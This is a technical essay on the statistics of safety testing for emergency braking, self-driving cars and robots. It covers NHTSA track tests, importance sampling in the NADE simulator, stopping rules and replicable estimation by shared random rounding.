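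In NHTSA's 2015 programme, carmakers submitted their own data, the agency ran confirmation tests, and a car that failed those tests lost its recommendation. The confirmation tests limit the advantage of submitting only the best result. A car that succeeds in 70% of runs has about a 96% chance of passing at least five of seven runs at least once in three attempts, but only a 65% chance of doing so in NHTSA's own test.

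Even a test that requires only five successes in seven runs usually separates very bad systems from good ones. A car that succeeds in 30% of runs passes only 3% of the time, and one that succeeds in 95% passes more than 99% of the time. This is useful when almost every new car has emergency braking but the quality varies.

### Failures a track test cannot measure

A pass is weak evidence even about the scenario tested. Five successes in seven runs rule out, at 95% confidence, only cars that succeed in fewer than about 34% of runs. A laboratory also cannot use this rule to distinguish between small failure rates. A car that fails in one run in ten passes 97% of the time, and one that fails in one in a hundred passes more than 99.9% of the time. Passing all 36 single runs is stronger evidence, but it rules out only an average failure rate above about 8%.

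Running the same scenarios more times would not give the failure rate in normal traffic either, because testers choose the conditions instead of drawing them from the nominal distribution. NHTSA chose its scenarios partly from crash statistics, which makes them relevant. They include crashes into stopped cars, which the 2015 notice puts at 975,000 a year. (The notice lists this as 16% of rear-end crashes, but it is more than half of the 1.7 million rear-end crashes listed elsewhere in the notice. The 16% is probably a share of all crashes.) Crash counts show which situations often end badly, but not how often drivers meet them or how the brakes perform in rain or on a bend.

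False braking is especially hard to measure on a track because it may happen only once in many thousands of miles. NHTSA acknowledges that it cannot recreate every cause and uses the steel plate as one common example. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on the proposed delay, reports that truck drivers have blamed guardrails on curves and shadows from overpasses. NHTSA has been investigating false braking in some Freightliner trucks since 2023, and the case has 18 complaints.

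The best evidence of how emergency braking performs in normal traffic has come from cars already on the road. A University of Michigan study that NHTSA cites covered 3.8 million General Motors vehicles and estimated that they caused 46% fewer rear-end crashes with emergency braking. Manufacturers need an estimate before they sell a car, however, and simulated traffic can provide far more varied encounters than a test track.

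## Estimating the crash risk of a self-driving system in simulated traffic

In a simulator, testers can draw the behaviour of every surrounding car from a model of normal traffic, the nominal distribution p, and count how often the tested car crashes. This gives an estimate of the crash rate, which a track test cannot provide, but crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous number of tests. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated a driving system that crashed about once in 1.5 million miles. To estimate its crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, they needed 141 million simulated drives of 400 metres each, which took 500 processor cores nearly three days. Testers may have to repeat the whole test for a new version of the software.

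Deliberately making the other cars behave dangerously reduced the number of simulated drives needed to a few thousand. Importance sampling then corrected the crash-risk estimate for the added danger.

### How importance sampling works

The tester draws conditions x from a distribution q in which dangerous conditions are more common than in normal traffic. Each result then gets the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), so a condition that comes up 100 times too often counts for a hundredth. After n tests the estimate is

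r_n = (1/n) Σ ψ(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i), with each x_i drawn from q

Suppose 1 in 1,000 encounters in normal traffic is a dangerous cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. The tested car crashes in 1% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate r* is 1 in 100,000 encounters. The tester makes cut-ins 100 times as common and weights each one by 1/100.

| In 100,000 tests | Drawn from normal traffic | Cut-ins 100 times as common |
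|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected crashes | 1 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/100 |
| Expected weighted total | 1 | 1 |
| Typical error, relative to r* | 100% | 10% |

Both methods give an average crash risk estimate of 1 in 100,000, but a tester who samples simulations from normal traffic has a 37% chance of seeing no crash.

The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out. The expected value of one weighted result is Σ q(x) · ψ(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x)ψ(x), which is r*. This requires q to be above zero wherever the car could fail in normal traffic, because weighting can't account for crashes the simulator never generates.

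Importance sampling does not always reduce the variance. When ψ is 0 or 1, the variance of one weighted result is

r* · W − r*²

where W is the average weight of the failures that would occur in normal traffic. Plain sampling has W = 1, so importance sampling helps only if W is below 1. In the example W is 1/100, and the tester needs about 100 times fewer tests for the same precision. The ideal q would generate nothing but failures, in the proportions in which they occur in normal traffic. Every result would then equal r*, and one test would be enough. Nobody can construct this q without already knowing r* and every condition in which the car fails, so testers have to approximate it.

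### Rare crashes with very large weights

Suppose the same car also crashes in 5% of encounters with debris on the road, and 1 encounter in 10,000 involves debris. This raises the true crash rate to 1.5 in 100,000. The tester has not thought of debris, and q happens to make it 100 times rarer than in normal traffic, so each debris crash has a weight of 100.

A laboratory that runs 100,000 tests has only about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing a debris crash. Out of 200 such laboratories, about 199 would report a crash rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is a third too low, and their data would give no sign of the error. The one that sees the crash would report about 1 in 1,000, which is 67 times the true rate. The average over all laboratories is correct, but a regulator with only one report can't calculate it.

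Testers can limit the weights by drawing from p with some probability ε and from the more dangerous distribution the rest of the time. Then q is never less than ε times p, so no weight exceeds 1/ε. With ε = 0.5, a debris crash would have a weight of at most 2, but half the tests would be ordinary traffic.

Testers can also cap the weights. Weng and colleagues assume that weights have an upper limit and say that testers can enforce one by truncation without compromising accuracy. This is true only if the cap rarely applies or rises as the test goes on. With the original q and a fixed cap of 2, laboratories would agree more often, but the debris crashes would almost disappear from their estimates, which would stay a third too low however many tests they ran.

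In adaptive importance sampling, the tester changes q during the test, using the results so far. The formula is the same except that each result has its own distribution:

r_n = (1/n) Σ ψ(x_i) · p(x_i)/q_i(x_i)

The estimate remains unbiased as long as the tester chooses each q_i before drawing x_i. Adaptation can greatly reduce the number of tests, but it can also make an early oversight worse. A tester who has seen twenty cut-in crashes and no debris crash will shift q further toward cut-ins and sample debris even less often. Two laboratories that adapt to their own results may also reach quite different distributions.

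### NADE's model of normal traffic

Feng and colleagues called their method the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment (NADE). They built its model of normal traffic from recordings of ordinary drivers in two University of Michigan projects. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second on dry roads in daylight, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

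The researchers sorted the data into six situations, such as following another car or changing lanes between two others. For each situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. Once a second, every background car in the simulator draws a random action according to the frequencies for its situation.

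Over about 20,000 km of simulated driving, the cars' speeds and the gaps between them closely matched the recordings. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the unusual combinations of actions that cause crashes. The model also assumes that all cars choose their actions simultaneously and independently, whereas real drivers watch each other and often back out of a conflict.

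### How NADE chooses an adversary

Each second, the program calculates the criticality of every action open to each nearby car:

criticality = probability of the action in normal traffic × probability that it leads to a crash

The second factor depends on how the tested car would react, but the tester does not know the car's software. Feng and colleagues therefore used in its place standard models of how drivers follow other cars and change lanes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the outcomes of many trials, to estimate the crash probabilities for car-following. This took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer.

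The program adds up the criticality of each car's possible actions. If the highest total exceeds a threshold, which can be zero, the moment counts as critical and that car becomes the adversary. With probability ε it acts as in normal traffic, and otherwise the program draws its action in proportion to criticality. All the other cars continue to behave normally. Here is one critical moment, with made-up numbers and ε = 0.5:

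| Adversary's action | Probability in normal traffic | Chance of a crash | Probability in NADE | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0.1% | 2% | 33.4% | 0.003 |
| Brake hard | 1% | 0.1% | 17.2% | 0.058 |
| Anything else | 98.9% | 0 | 49.5% | 2 |

The weight of a drive is the product of the weights at its critical moments, so a crash after two such cut-ins would count as about 0.000009 of a crash.

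Multiplying weights is also why the program changes so few actions. A 400-metre drive involves about 90 actions by nearby cars. If the program changed all of them, and each weight had an average of 1 and a variance of only 0.1, the weight of the drive would have a variance of 1.1⁹⁰ − 1, or about 5,300. If it changed only two, the variance would be 0.21. In the experiments, NADE changed about 1.6% of nearby cars' actions, or one or two per drive.

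The limit of 1/ε applies to each critical moment, so the weight of a whole drive can be much larger. If ε is 0.1 and a drive has three critical moments, a crash that the stand-in models failed to predict can have a weight of 1,000. The estimate remains unbiased despite such errors in the models, but its variance may become large.

### The claimed speed-up

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driving systems. AV-I used standard driver models, and AV-II was trained with reinforcement learning. They stopped each test when the estimate was precise to within 30% at 90% confidence.

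| | AV-I | AV-II |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1.54 million |
| Drives needed in normal traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Drives needed in NADE, main result | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |
| Drives needed in NADE, averages of ten runs | 114,000 to 185,000 | 2,270 to 9,400 |

The averages are for three values of ε. AV-II crashed in 4.6% of its NADE drives, so the average crash counted as about 1/285,000 of a crash in normal traffic. The gain was smaller for AV-I, even though the stand-in models were of the same kind as AV-I.

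The number of drives varied widely in these results. The main result for AV-II is more than twice the largest of its three averages and ten times the smallest. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times because of this randomness, but a laboratory would normally run the test once.

AV-II's average test took 4 to 17 seconds instead of nearly three days. However, the estimate covers only highway traffic and excludes perception failures, such as a camera missing a car in heavy rain.

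### A learned adversary and later work

NADE's q depends on a hand-built measure of danger. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead trained a neural network to choose the adversarial actions. They derived the network's reward from the variance of the crash estimate, so a higher reward means the estimate needs fewer tests.

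Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. The 2023 method removes those moments from the training data. In one training task, it removed 99.3% of all moments, and a network trained on the rest learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

In some versions of the method, the network gathered training data with its own current q, and the finished test underestimated the crash rate even though the weighting formula is unbiased. The likely cause, as in the debris example, is that q gave some crashes too little probability for them to appear in a test of practical length. Feng and colleagues avoided this by gathering the data with a fixed distribution.

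With the fixed distribution, the method needed an average of 91,000 drives to estimate a crash rate that would have taken 190 million drives to estimate in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues checked the estimate against 234 million drives in normal traffic. At the crash rate they report, 1.58 per 10 million drives, those drives would contain only about 37 crashes, so the check has a margin of about ±32% at 95% confidence and could reveal only a large bias.

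They also tested a real Lincoln car on two tracks while a computer fed virtual traffic to its driving system. The estimates reached the 30% threshold after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic. A certification laboratory could do this many runs, which is probably the method's most important advance for physical testing.

The same research group has also improved the model of normal traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* presents a neural-network model of urban traffic that could replace NADE's tables of frequencies and also aims to reproduce real crash rates and crash types. A better p makes the estimate more relevant, but it also changes r*, so two laboratories must use the same version of the model. But Capito and colleagues say they could not apply their own method to the p used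 in NADE because it was not public.

Adversaries have become more adjustable too. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the tester sets how aggressively another car behaves at a junction without signals, in a highway lane change or on a merging ramp. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes virtual and physical vehicles and makes the traffic more aggressive when the tested car copes well. A fixed setting helps laboratories create the same conditions. Automatic adjustment helps find a car's limits, but it gives each car a different test, so testers cannot rank the cars by raw crash counts. To turn the crashes into a rate for normal traffic, the tester would still need the probability of every action under both p and q.

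### The relative half-width rule

Testers who use importance sampling often let the results decide when to stop. After each test they calculate the relative half-width, half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate:

RHW = z · s_n / (r_n · √n)

Here s_n is the standard deviation of the n weighted results, and z is 1.645 for 90% confidence or 1.96 for 95%. Testing stops when RHW falls to a chosen threshold h. Feng and colleagues used h = 0.3 at 90% confidence in both papers.

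In plain sampling, the rule requires about (z/h)² crashes, which is 30 for a threshold of 0.3 at 90% confidence and about 4,270 for 0.03 at 95%. At 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives, 30 crashes take 190 million drives, which matches the 2023 paper's figure for normal traffic.

Importance sampling gives crashes different weights, so the rule waits for an effective number of crashes, roughly

(Σw)² / Σw²

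where both sums run over the crashes. If all weights are equal, this is the actual number of crashes, and otherwise it is smaller. Suppose a test needs 30 equally weighted crashes. If one more crash occurs with 30 times the weight of the others, the test will need nearly 150 ordinary crashes before it can stop.

If that heavy crash comes later, the test may stop before reaching it. The laboratory then reports a lower crash rate after a much shorter test, with a half-width that looks just as good. The stopping rule depends only on crashes that have already occurred, so a low half-width is weak evidence that q covers all the important ones.

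### One hundred runs of the same test

Capito and colleagues ran NADE, a published crash-risk test, 100 times on AV2, one of NADE's original driving systems, and got 100 different results. The longest run took nearly 90,000 tests. Runs on two other driving algorithms, which they describe as generally worse, never took more than about 4,000. They concluded that the method was not repeatable and that the number of tests it required was unpredictable.

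This many different estimates is expected, because each one is a sum of many tiny weights. Any unrounded importance sampling estimate would fail the strict definition of a repeatable test.

The spread of the estimates matters more. Weng and colleagues, who present the same runs in pairs, give the stopping threshold as 0.03 at 95% confidence. With that threshold, two estimates should differ by less than about 4.2% in 95% of pairs, and the highest of 100 estimates should be about 8% above the lowest. Differences of this size are ordinary sampling error and would rarely affect a decision unless the car was close to a pass limit.

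However, the reported numbers of tests do not fit a threshold of 0.03. Comparing the savings that Weng and colleagues report for their later, rounded version of NADE shows that the longest run took about 7.5 times as many tests as the average, so the average was about 12,000. If AV2 crashed in 4.6% of drives, as AV-II did in 2021, even equally weighted crashes would take almost 90,000 drives to reach 0.03. Scaling up the 2021 averages gives between 320,000 and 1.3 million drives.

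The reported numbers fit the original threshold of 0.3 much better. If the runs used that threshold, 95% of pairs of estimates would differ by at most 42%, and the highest of 100 estimates would be about twice the lowest. This would also explain why Weng and colleagues call the outcomes significantly divergent. The published code may instead produce crashes far more often than the 2021 experiments did. Until someone settles this, the runs are poor evidence of how widely NADE's estimates scatter at a given threshold.

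The variation in test effort is a separate problem, and neither threshold explains it. With equally weighted crashes, the longest of 100 runs should exceed the average by about 4% at a threshold of 0.03, and by less than 50% at 0.3. A run 7.5 times as long as the average suggests that a few crashes had very large weights. This matters little in simulation, since 90,000 drives would take under three minutes on the computers that Feng and colleagues used. It could be a serious problem on a test track, where a test expected to take 156 drives might need more than 1,000.

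Much of the gap between AV2 and the two worse algorithms probably comes from the difference in their crash rates. To reach a given relative precision, a tester needs a certain effective number of crashes, and a car that crashes 20 times as often produces them in about a twentieth of the tests. This is also true of plain sampling. Differences in how well q suits each car may add to the gap.

Capito and colleagues are still right that this makes a testing programme hard to plan. The laboratory cannot predict how much testing it will need without already knowing roughly how often the car crashes, and the makers of the safest cars face the longest tests. Fixing the number of tests in advance would solve this problem but leave the precision uncertain, and the laboratories' estimates would still differ.

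## Making a statistical query repeatable by random rounding

Two laboratories that round their estimates to the middle of a wide cell can still disagree when a cell boundary lies close to the true value. In *Reproducibility in Learning*, Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by placing the cells at random and giving every laboratory the same placement. They proved how often two runs will then agree and how many samples this takes. They developed the method for machine learning, and Capito and colleagues later applied it to robot testing.

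### The definition

Write A(s; r) for the result of a procedure A that uses samples s and random numbers r. The procedure is repeatable with disagreement probability β if, for every distribution D that the samples could come from,

Pr[A(s₁; r) = A(s₂; r)] ≥ 1 − β

Here s₁ and s₂ are two independent sets of samples from D, and r is the same in both runs. Recent work such as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) still uses this definition.

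Here each sample is the result of one robot test, and D depends on both the robot and the nominal distribution p. The shared random numbers r cover only choices within the procedure, such as where the cells start. Each laboratory draws its own test conditions. If laboratories shared those draws too, they would run identical tests, and in a deterministic simulator they would get the same results however few tests they ran.

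The words "for every distribution" mean that the guarantee must hold for any robot, including one whose failure rate is exactly at a pass limit. A repeatable result can still be wrong, since a procedure that always reports 1% is perfectly repeatable. Impagliazzo and colleagues therefore also require the reported number to lie within τ of the true value r*, except with probability c.

### The rounding procedure

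1. Before testing starts, someone draws a random offset between 0 and the cell width α and gives it to every laboratory.
2. The first cell boundary is at the offset, and the others follow at intervals of α.
3. Each laboratory runs n tests and calculates the average result.
4. It reports the midpoint of the cell that contains this average.

Suppose the cells are 0.4 percentage points wide, and two laboratories measure failure rates of 0.97% and 1.06%. If the offset is 0.1 points, the boundaries are at 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.9% and 1.3%, and both laboratories report 1.1%. If the offset is 0.2 points, a boundary at 1.0% separates the two estimates, so one laboratory reports 0.8% and the other 1.2%. The estimates are 0.09 points apart, so the chance that a boundary separates them is 0.09/0.4, or about 23%.

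### Why two runs agree

The general proof uses the same reasoning. The cell boundaries are α apart and start at a uniformly random point, so two estimates a distance d < α apart fall into different cells with probability d/α.

With sampling error γ and failure chance c, two estimates are no more than 2γ apart, except with probability at most 2c. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most

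2γ/α + 2c

Setting this equal to β gives 2γ/α = β − 2c, which is possible only if β is larger than 2c.

Rounding moves an estimate by at most half a cell, so the total error is at most γ + α/2. Setting this equal to τ and solving the two equations gives

α = 2τ / (1 + β − 2c)

γ = τ(β − 2c) / (1 + β − 2c)

The remaining step is to find how many tests keep the sampling error below γ. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer for any independent results between 0 and 1: the probability that their average differs from r* by more than γ is at most 2e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to c gives

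n = ln(2/c) / (2γ²)

For results between a and b, the number of tests is (b − a)² times as large. (Impagliazzo and colleagues call this a Chernoff bound, a name that covers a family of similar inequalities.)

The published proof is correct, and both it and the algorithm use the right cell width. However, the paper's introduction gives the width as roughly τ/β, which for β = 0.1 would be ten times the permitted error.

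Accuracy alone would take ln(2/c)/(2τ²) tests. Repeatability multiplies this by

((1 + β − 2c) / (β − 2c))²

which is about 182 for β = 0.1 and c = 0.01. With these values, estimating a failure rate to within five percentage points takes about 1,060 tests, while making two laboratories report the same number takes about 193,000.

### Why the offset must be random and shared

With fixed cells, two laboratories testing a robot whose true failure rate is exactly on a cell boundary agree only about half the time, however many tests they run. The same happens with a robot exactly on a pass limit. More tests narrow the range of failure rates where this happens but never eliminate it, so fixed cells can't satisfy a definition of repeatability that covers every robot.

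For any given robot, a random offset makes it unlikely that a rounding boundary falls too close to r*. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a boundary falls within γ of r* with probability 2γ/α, or 8%. In the other 92% of cases, two laboratories agree at least 98% of the time.

The 90% guarantee applies before the offset is drawn. Once the offset is public, a particular robot may be one of the unlucky 8%, and repeating the test with the same offset won't help. Using one offset for many years would also be unwise. If several makers design to the same failure rate, a boundary at that rate would affect all their robots. A maker who knew the boundaries in advance could aim just below one, so that rounding lowered the reported rate by almost half a cell. A regulator could avoid both problems by drawing a new offset for each robot after the maker has submitted it.

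Sharing the offset is as important as drawing it at random. If each laboratory drew its own offset, their cells would have different midpoints and their reports would almost never match. Impagliazzo and colleagues say that independent parties can replicate a result only if the original randomness is public. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) compares sharing randomness to sharing a program's random seed, and cites two proofs that some learning tasks have no repeatable procedure without shared randomness.

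Testers who don't want random rounding in a safety test could accept a weaker guarantee. If fixed cells are wider than 2γ, at most one boundary can lie within γ of r*, so nearly all laboratories will report one of two neighbouring midpoints. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, list replicability, in which every run must give an answer from a short list. The weaker guarantee would be good enough for comparing published failure rates, but it would not settle a dispute over a pass limit that lies between the two midpoints.

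### Why no procedure can avoid the cost

Impagliazzo and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any repeatable estimate with total error τ needs on the order of 1/(τ²β²) samples. The number of samples that random rounding needs therefore grows about as slowly as possible as β shrinks.

The proof uses a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/2 − τ or 1/2 + τ, and a tester must decide which. A tester who can repeatably estimate the probability of heads to within τ can also make this decision repeatably, by checking whether the estimate is above 1/2. So the repeatable estimate needs at least as many tosses as the repeatable decision.

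Once the shared random numbers are fixed at a typical value, the procedure is a fixed rule that accepts a coin of bias p, meaning it calls the bias high, with probability Acc(p). This probability is below 1/4 for the low coin and above 3/4 for the high one. Acc(p) changes continuously with p, so it equals 1/2 for some coin in between, and two runs on that coin disagree half the time.

Two coins are hard to tell apart after m tosses if their biases differ by much less than 1/√m, so Acc(p) cannot change quickly with p. It stays between 1/3 and 2/3 over a range of biases about 1/√m wide, and two runs on any coin in this range disagree with probability at least 4/9. A bias p chosen at random between 1/2 − τ and 1/2 + τ falls in this range with probability of order 1/(τ√m). A repeatable procedure must keep this probability down to about β, so m must be at least of order 1/(τ²β²).

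A repeatable rule has to switch from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting within a range of biases about τβ wide. Such a rule can tell apart two coins whose biases differ by only τβ, which takes about 1/(τβ)² tosses.

The bound shows how the number of tosses required grows as τ and β shrink, but it is little use for planning a particular test. With the constants from the proof included, the minimum is only about 1/(26,000 τ²β²), which is two tosses for τ = 0.05 and β = 0.1.

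It also does not carry over directly to rare failures. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original proof covers only coins with biases between 1/4 and 3/4. Results vary much less when failures are rare, so an estimate with the same absolute error takes fewer tests. Hopkins, Impagliazzo and colleagues (2024), in *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics*, proved a bound that allows for this. To distinguish a failure rate of p₀ from a higher rate q₀ repeatably, a tester needs a number of samples of order

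q₀ / ((q₀ − p₀)²β²)

in the worst case. They also gave a procedure that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

### A robot that fails once in 1,000 tests

Suppose a robot's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and a regulator wants to know it to within 0.0002, a fifth of its value. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the formulas give a cell width α of 0.00037 and a sampling error γ of 0.0000148.

With this many tests, the number of failures closely follows a normal distribution. The number of tests needed is then about

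n = z² · r*(1 − r*) / γ²

where z is 2.576 for c = 0.01. This gives 30 million tests. With τ in place of γ, which gives the cost of accuracy alone, the answer is 166,000.

Hoeffding's inequality requires 12 billion tests, 400 times as many as the normal approximation. Most of the difference arises because the inequality has to hold for every possible robot, including one that fails half its tests, whose results have 250 times the variance of those from a robot that fails 1 in 1,000. The rest arises because Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the normal approximation even when the variance is the same.

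Testers can avoid most of this cost if they can guarantee that the failure rate is no higher than some limit q. The version of the Chernoff bound that Hopkins and colleagues use then gives

n = 3q · ln(2/c) / γ²

This is 72 million tests for q = 1 in 1,000 and 145 million for q = 1 in 500. The guarantee depends on the limit being right, but not on the normal approximation.

The proof of agreement is also cautious, because it treats any two estimates within γ of r* as if they were 2γ apart, although most pairs are much closer. Because the offset is uniform, the true probability of disagreement is at most the average distance between two estimates divided by α. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, this average distance is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. After 30 million tests, two laboratories would therefore disagree less than 2% of the time, rather than 10%. If we recalculate α and n so that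 this bound equals 10%, with the same limit on total error, the requirement falls to 1.7 million tests.

| Allowed disagreement | Proof with Hoeffding's inequality | Proof with normal approximation | Average distance with normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement (accuracy alone) | 66 million | 166,000 | 166,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 billion | 7.1 million | 730,000 |
| 10% | 12 billion | 30 million | 1.7 million |
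| 5% | 78 billion | 195 million | 4.8 million |

The last column is the most realistic estimate, but it assumes that the tester already knows roughly how often the robot fails. Even with that knowledge, repeatability at β = 0.1 requires ten times as many tests as accuracy alone. On a rig that takes five minutes per test, 166,000 tests would take about 19 months, 1.7 million would take 16 years and 30 million would take nearly three centuries. Without importance sampling, repeatable estimates of rare failures are feasible only in simulation or with large fleets.

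Rounding estimates to make them match also lowers their resolution. In the 30-million-test version, a cell is 37% as wide as the failure rate. Two robots that fail 0.9 and 1.1 times per 1,000 tests would get the same reported rate a little under half the time. Otherwise, their reported rates would differ by 0.37 per 1,000, nearly twice the real difference.

The theorem also assumes that both laboratories draw results from exactly the same distribution. Suppose one has a slightly rougher floor, on which the robot fails 1.1 times per 1,000 tests instead of once. Even after very many tests, the estimates will differ by about 0.0001, and a rounding boundary will fall between them about 27% of the time. ISO's reproducibility conditions include such differences, so laboratories need to calibrate their rigs against each other before they can rely on β.

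### Stopping early when no boundary is near

For most offsets, no boundary is close to r*, so a rough estimate is enough to identify the right cell. Hopkins and colleagues use this to reduce the average number of samples. Their procedure works in rounds, each with more samples than the last. After each round, it checks whether the estimate, with a margin for error on both sides, fits inside one cell. If so, it stops and reports that cell's midpoint.

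If the nearest boundary is at a distance x from r*, the procedure needs about 1/x² samples. Since the offset is random, x is roughly uniform, and averaging 1/x² over distances from τβ to τ gives

(1/τ) ∫ (1/x²) dx ≈ 1/(τ²β)

The average number of samples thus grows with 1/β instead of 1/β², while the worst case stays the same. Hopkins and colleagues also show that no procedure's average can grow more slowly than 1/β. If one did, a tester could stop it whenever it reached 1/β times its average length, which would rarely happen, and so beat the lower bound for the worst case.

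For the robot that fails once in 1,000 tests, laboratories would need about 4.6 million tests on average instead of 30 million if they could stop as soon as their sampling error was smaller than the distance to the nearest boundary. For half of all offsets, they would need fewer than 800,000. These figures exclude the extra tests needed to allow for checking the results repeatedly.

The published version is far from this ideal because its constants are chosen to simplify the proof. It uses cells only τ/8 wide and does not take advantage of a low failure rate. In this example it would need more than 2 trillion tests before it could stop, so a laboratory would have to redesign it before use.

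Early stopping also makes the number of tests unpredictable, as the relative half-width rule did. But here the number depends mainly on the distance between r* and the nearest boundary, which is the same for every laboratory that tests the robot, so two laboratories would tend to need similar numbers of tests.

### A random pass limit

Regulators often need a pass-or-fail verdict more than a number. Using the same randomly chosen pass limit in all laboratories makes verdicts more repeatable, just as random rounding cells make numerical results more repeatable.

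Suppose the regulator draws the limit uniformly between 0.5% and 1.5%, and a robot's true failure rate is 1%. Two laboratories disagree only if the limit falls between their estimates. They agree about 89% of the time with 10,000 tests each, and about 96% of the time with 100,000 each.

Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers*, proved that any repeatable procedure with a yes-or-no answer can be converted into one of this form, which calculates a number from the data and compares it with a random threshold. The conversion takes no more samples and loses no accuracy. A regulator who wants repeatable verdicts for every robot therefore gains nothing by looking for another kind of procedure.

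An obvious objection is that a random limit is unfair. Two robots with the same 1% failure rate could get different verdicts if the regulator drew a new limit for each, and a maker would not know the limit while designing the robot. Makers can protect themselves by aiming for the bottom of the range, which in this example means halving the failure rate. That may suit a regulator, but it makes the standard stricter in effect.

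Aamand and colleagues also reduced the cost of a very small failure chance c. Earlier procedures for the coin problem needed of order ln(1/c)/(τ²β²) tosses, so a stricter c multiplied the cost of repeatability. In the new version the two costs are added:

ln(1/c)/τ² + 1/(τ²β²)

Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Composition*, obtained a similar improvement for a broad class of problems, including statistical queries. They split the data into two parts and require a low chance of failure only from the part that does not have to be repeatable. A regulator can therefore ask for 99.9% confidence in the accuracy of a safety test's result without laboratories needing much more data to agree.

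### Many results from one test programme

A test report usually contains several numbers, such as rates of falls, collisions and late stops. If a report has 36 numbers and each has an independent 5% chance of disagreement, two laboratories will match on all of them only 16% of the time. The simple remedy is to limit each number's chance of disagreement to 1/36 of the total allowed for the report. Since the number of tests needed grows with 1/β², where β is the allowed chance of disagreement, the stricter limit requires about 1,300 times as many tests, even if every test contributes to all 36 numbers.

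Banihashem and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed can instead grow almost in proportion to the number of results, so 36 results need about 36 times as many samples as one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their method coordinates the procedures so that disagreements tend to fall in the same few pairs of runs.

Hopkins and colleagues found a geometric version of the problem. A set of N averages is a point in N-dimensional space, and rounding it means dividing that space into cells. Two nearby estimates disagree when a cell wall separates them, so the best cells have the least surface for their volume. Rounding each average separately gives cubes, which have more surface than necessary. Rounder cells need fewer samples, but every known way of computing the best ones takes time that grows exponentially with N.

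Training a repeatable classifier is harder still, because two runs must choose the same candidate from a large set. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) constructs a problem in which the number of samples must grow almost as fast as (log H)^(3/2), where H is the number of candidates. Without the repeatability requirement, a number of samples proportional to log H is enough.

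The reduction in samples that Banihashem and colleagues found applies only if the testers fix all the questions in advance. If they choose each question after seeing the previous answers, the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of questions in the worst case, because the procedure must give each answer before the next question is chosen and so can't coordinate the disagreements across questions. A certification programme with a published list of measures can therefore need far fewer samples to be repeatable than an investigation in which engineers use each result to decide what to measure next.

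## Push tests on a pendulum and a simulated walking robot

Random rounding requires the same number of tests however the tester draws the conditions, even though importance sampling, used well, may give a much more precise estimate from those tests. In a paper accepted for the 2025 robotics conference ICRA, Capito and colleagues tried to combine the two methods. They calculate the number of tests in advance from how far q, the distribution the tester draws from, differs from the nominal distribution p. They applied this to simulated push tests, in which a balancing machine gets a sudden push and the tester records whether it falls.

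### Setting the number of tests from a divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/q(x))

This is the average logarithm of the importance weight over conditions drawn from p. It is zero if p and q are identical and positive otherwise. In the earlier traffic example, raising cut-ins from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 10 gives a divergence of 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9), or about 0.1.

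Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that an accurate estimate generally takes about e^D tests. For results that are 0 or 1, if the tester runs n = e^(D + t) tests, the average distance between the estimate and the true value r* is at most

√r* · (e^(−t/4) + 2√P)

where P is the probability, under p, that the logarithm of the weight exceeds D + t/2. Raising t means running more tests, which shrinks the bound.

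Capito and colleagues build their procedure on this theorem:

1. The organiser of the test sets the cell width to α = 2τ/(1 + β), draws a random offset and shares it with every laboratory.
2. Starting from t = 0, the organiser raises t in small steps until the bound on the average error falls to βτ/(1 + β).
3. Each laboratory runs n = e^(D + t) tests with conditions drawn from q and rounds the weighted average to the midpoint of its cell.

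To evaluate the bound, the organiser needs p, q and r̄, the highest failure rate among the robots that may take the test. Nothing else about a robot enters the calculation. (The last line of the published pseudocode rounds to the nearest whole number of cells and leaves out the offset, so its result can be off by a whole cell instead of half. The text describes the midpoint rule correctly.)

### One limit on effort for every robot

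Capito and colleagues also want a second property, reliability, which means that a test is repeatable and that no run on any robot in a given class takes more than a stated number of tests. Here the class is all robots with a failure rate of at most r̄. Tests that stop when the relative half-width is small enough lack this property, as the re-runs of the NADE crash-risk test showed. With a fixed n, a laboratory can quote a price and book its track before seeing the robot, and the maker of a very safe robot does not pay for a longer test.

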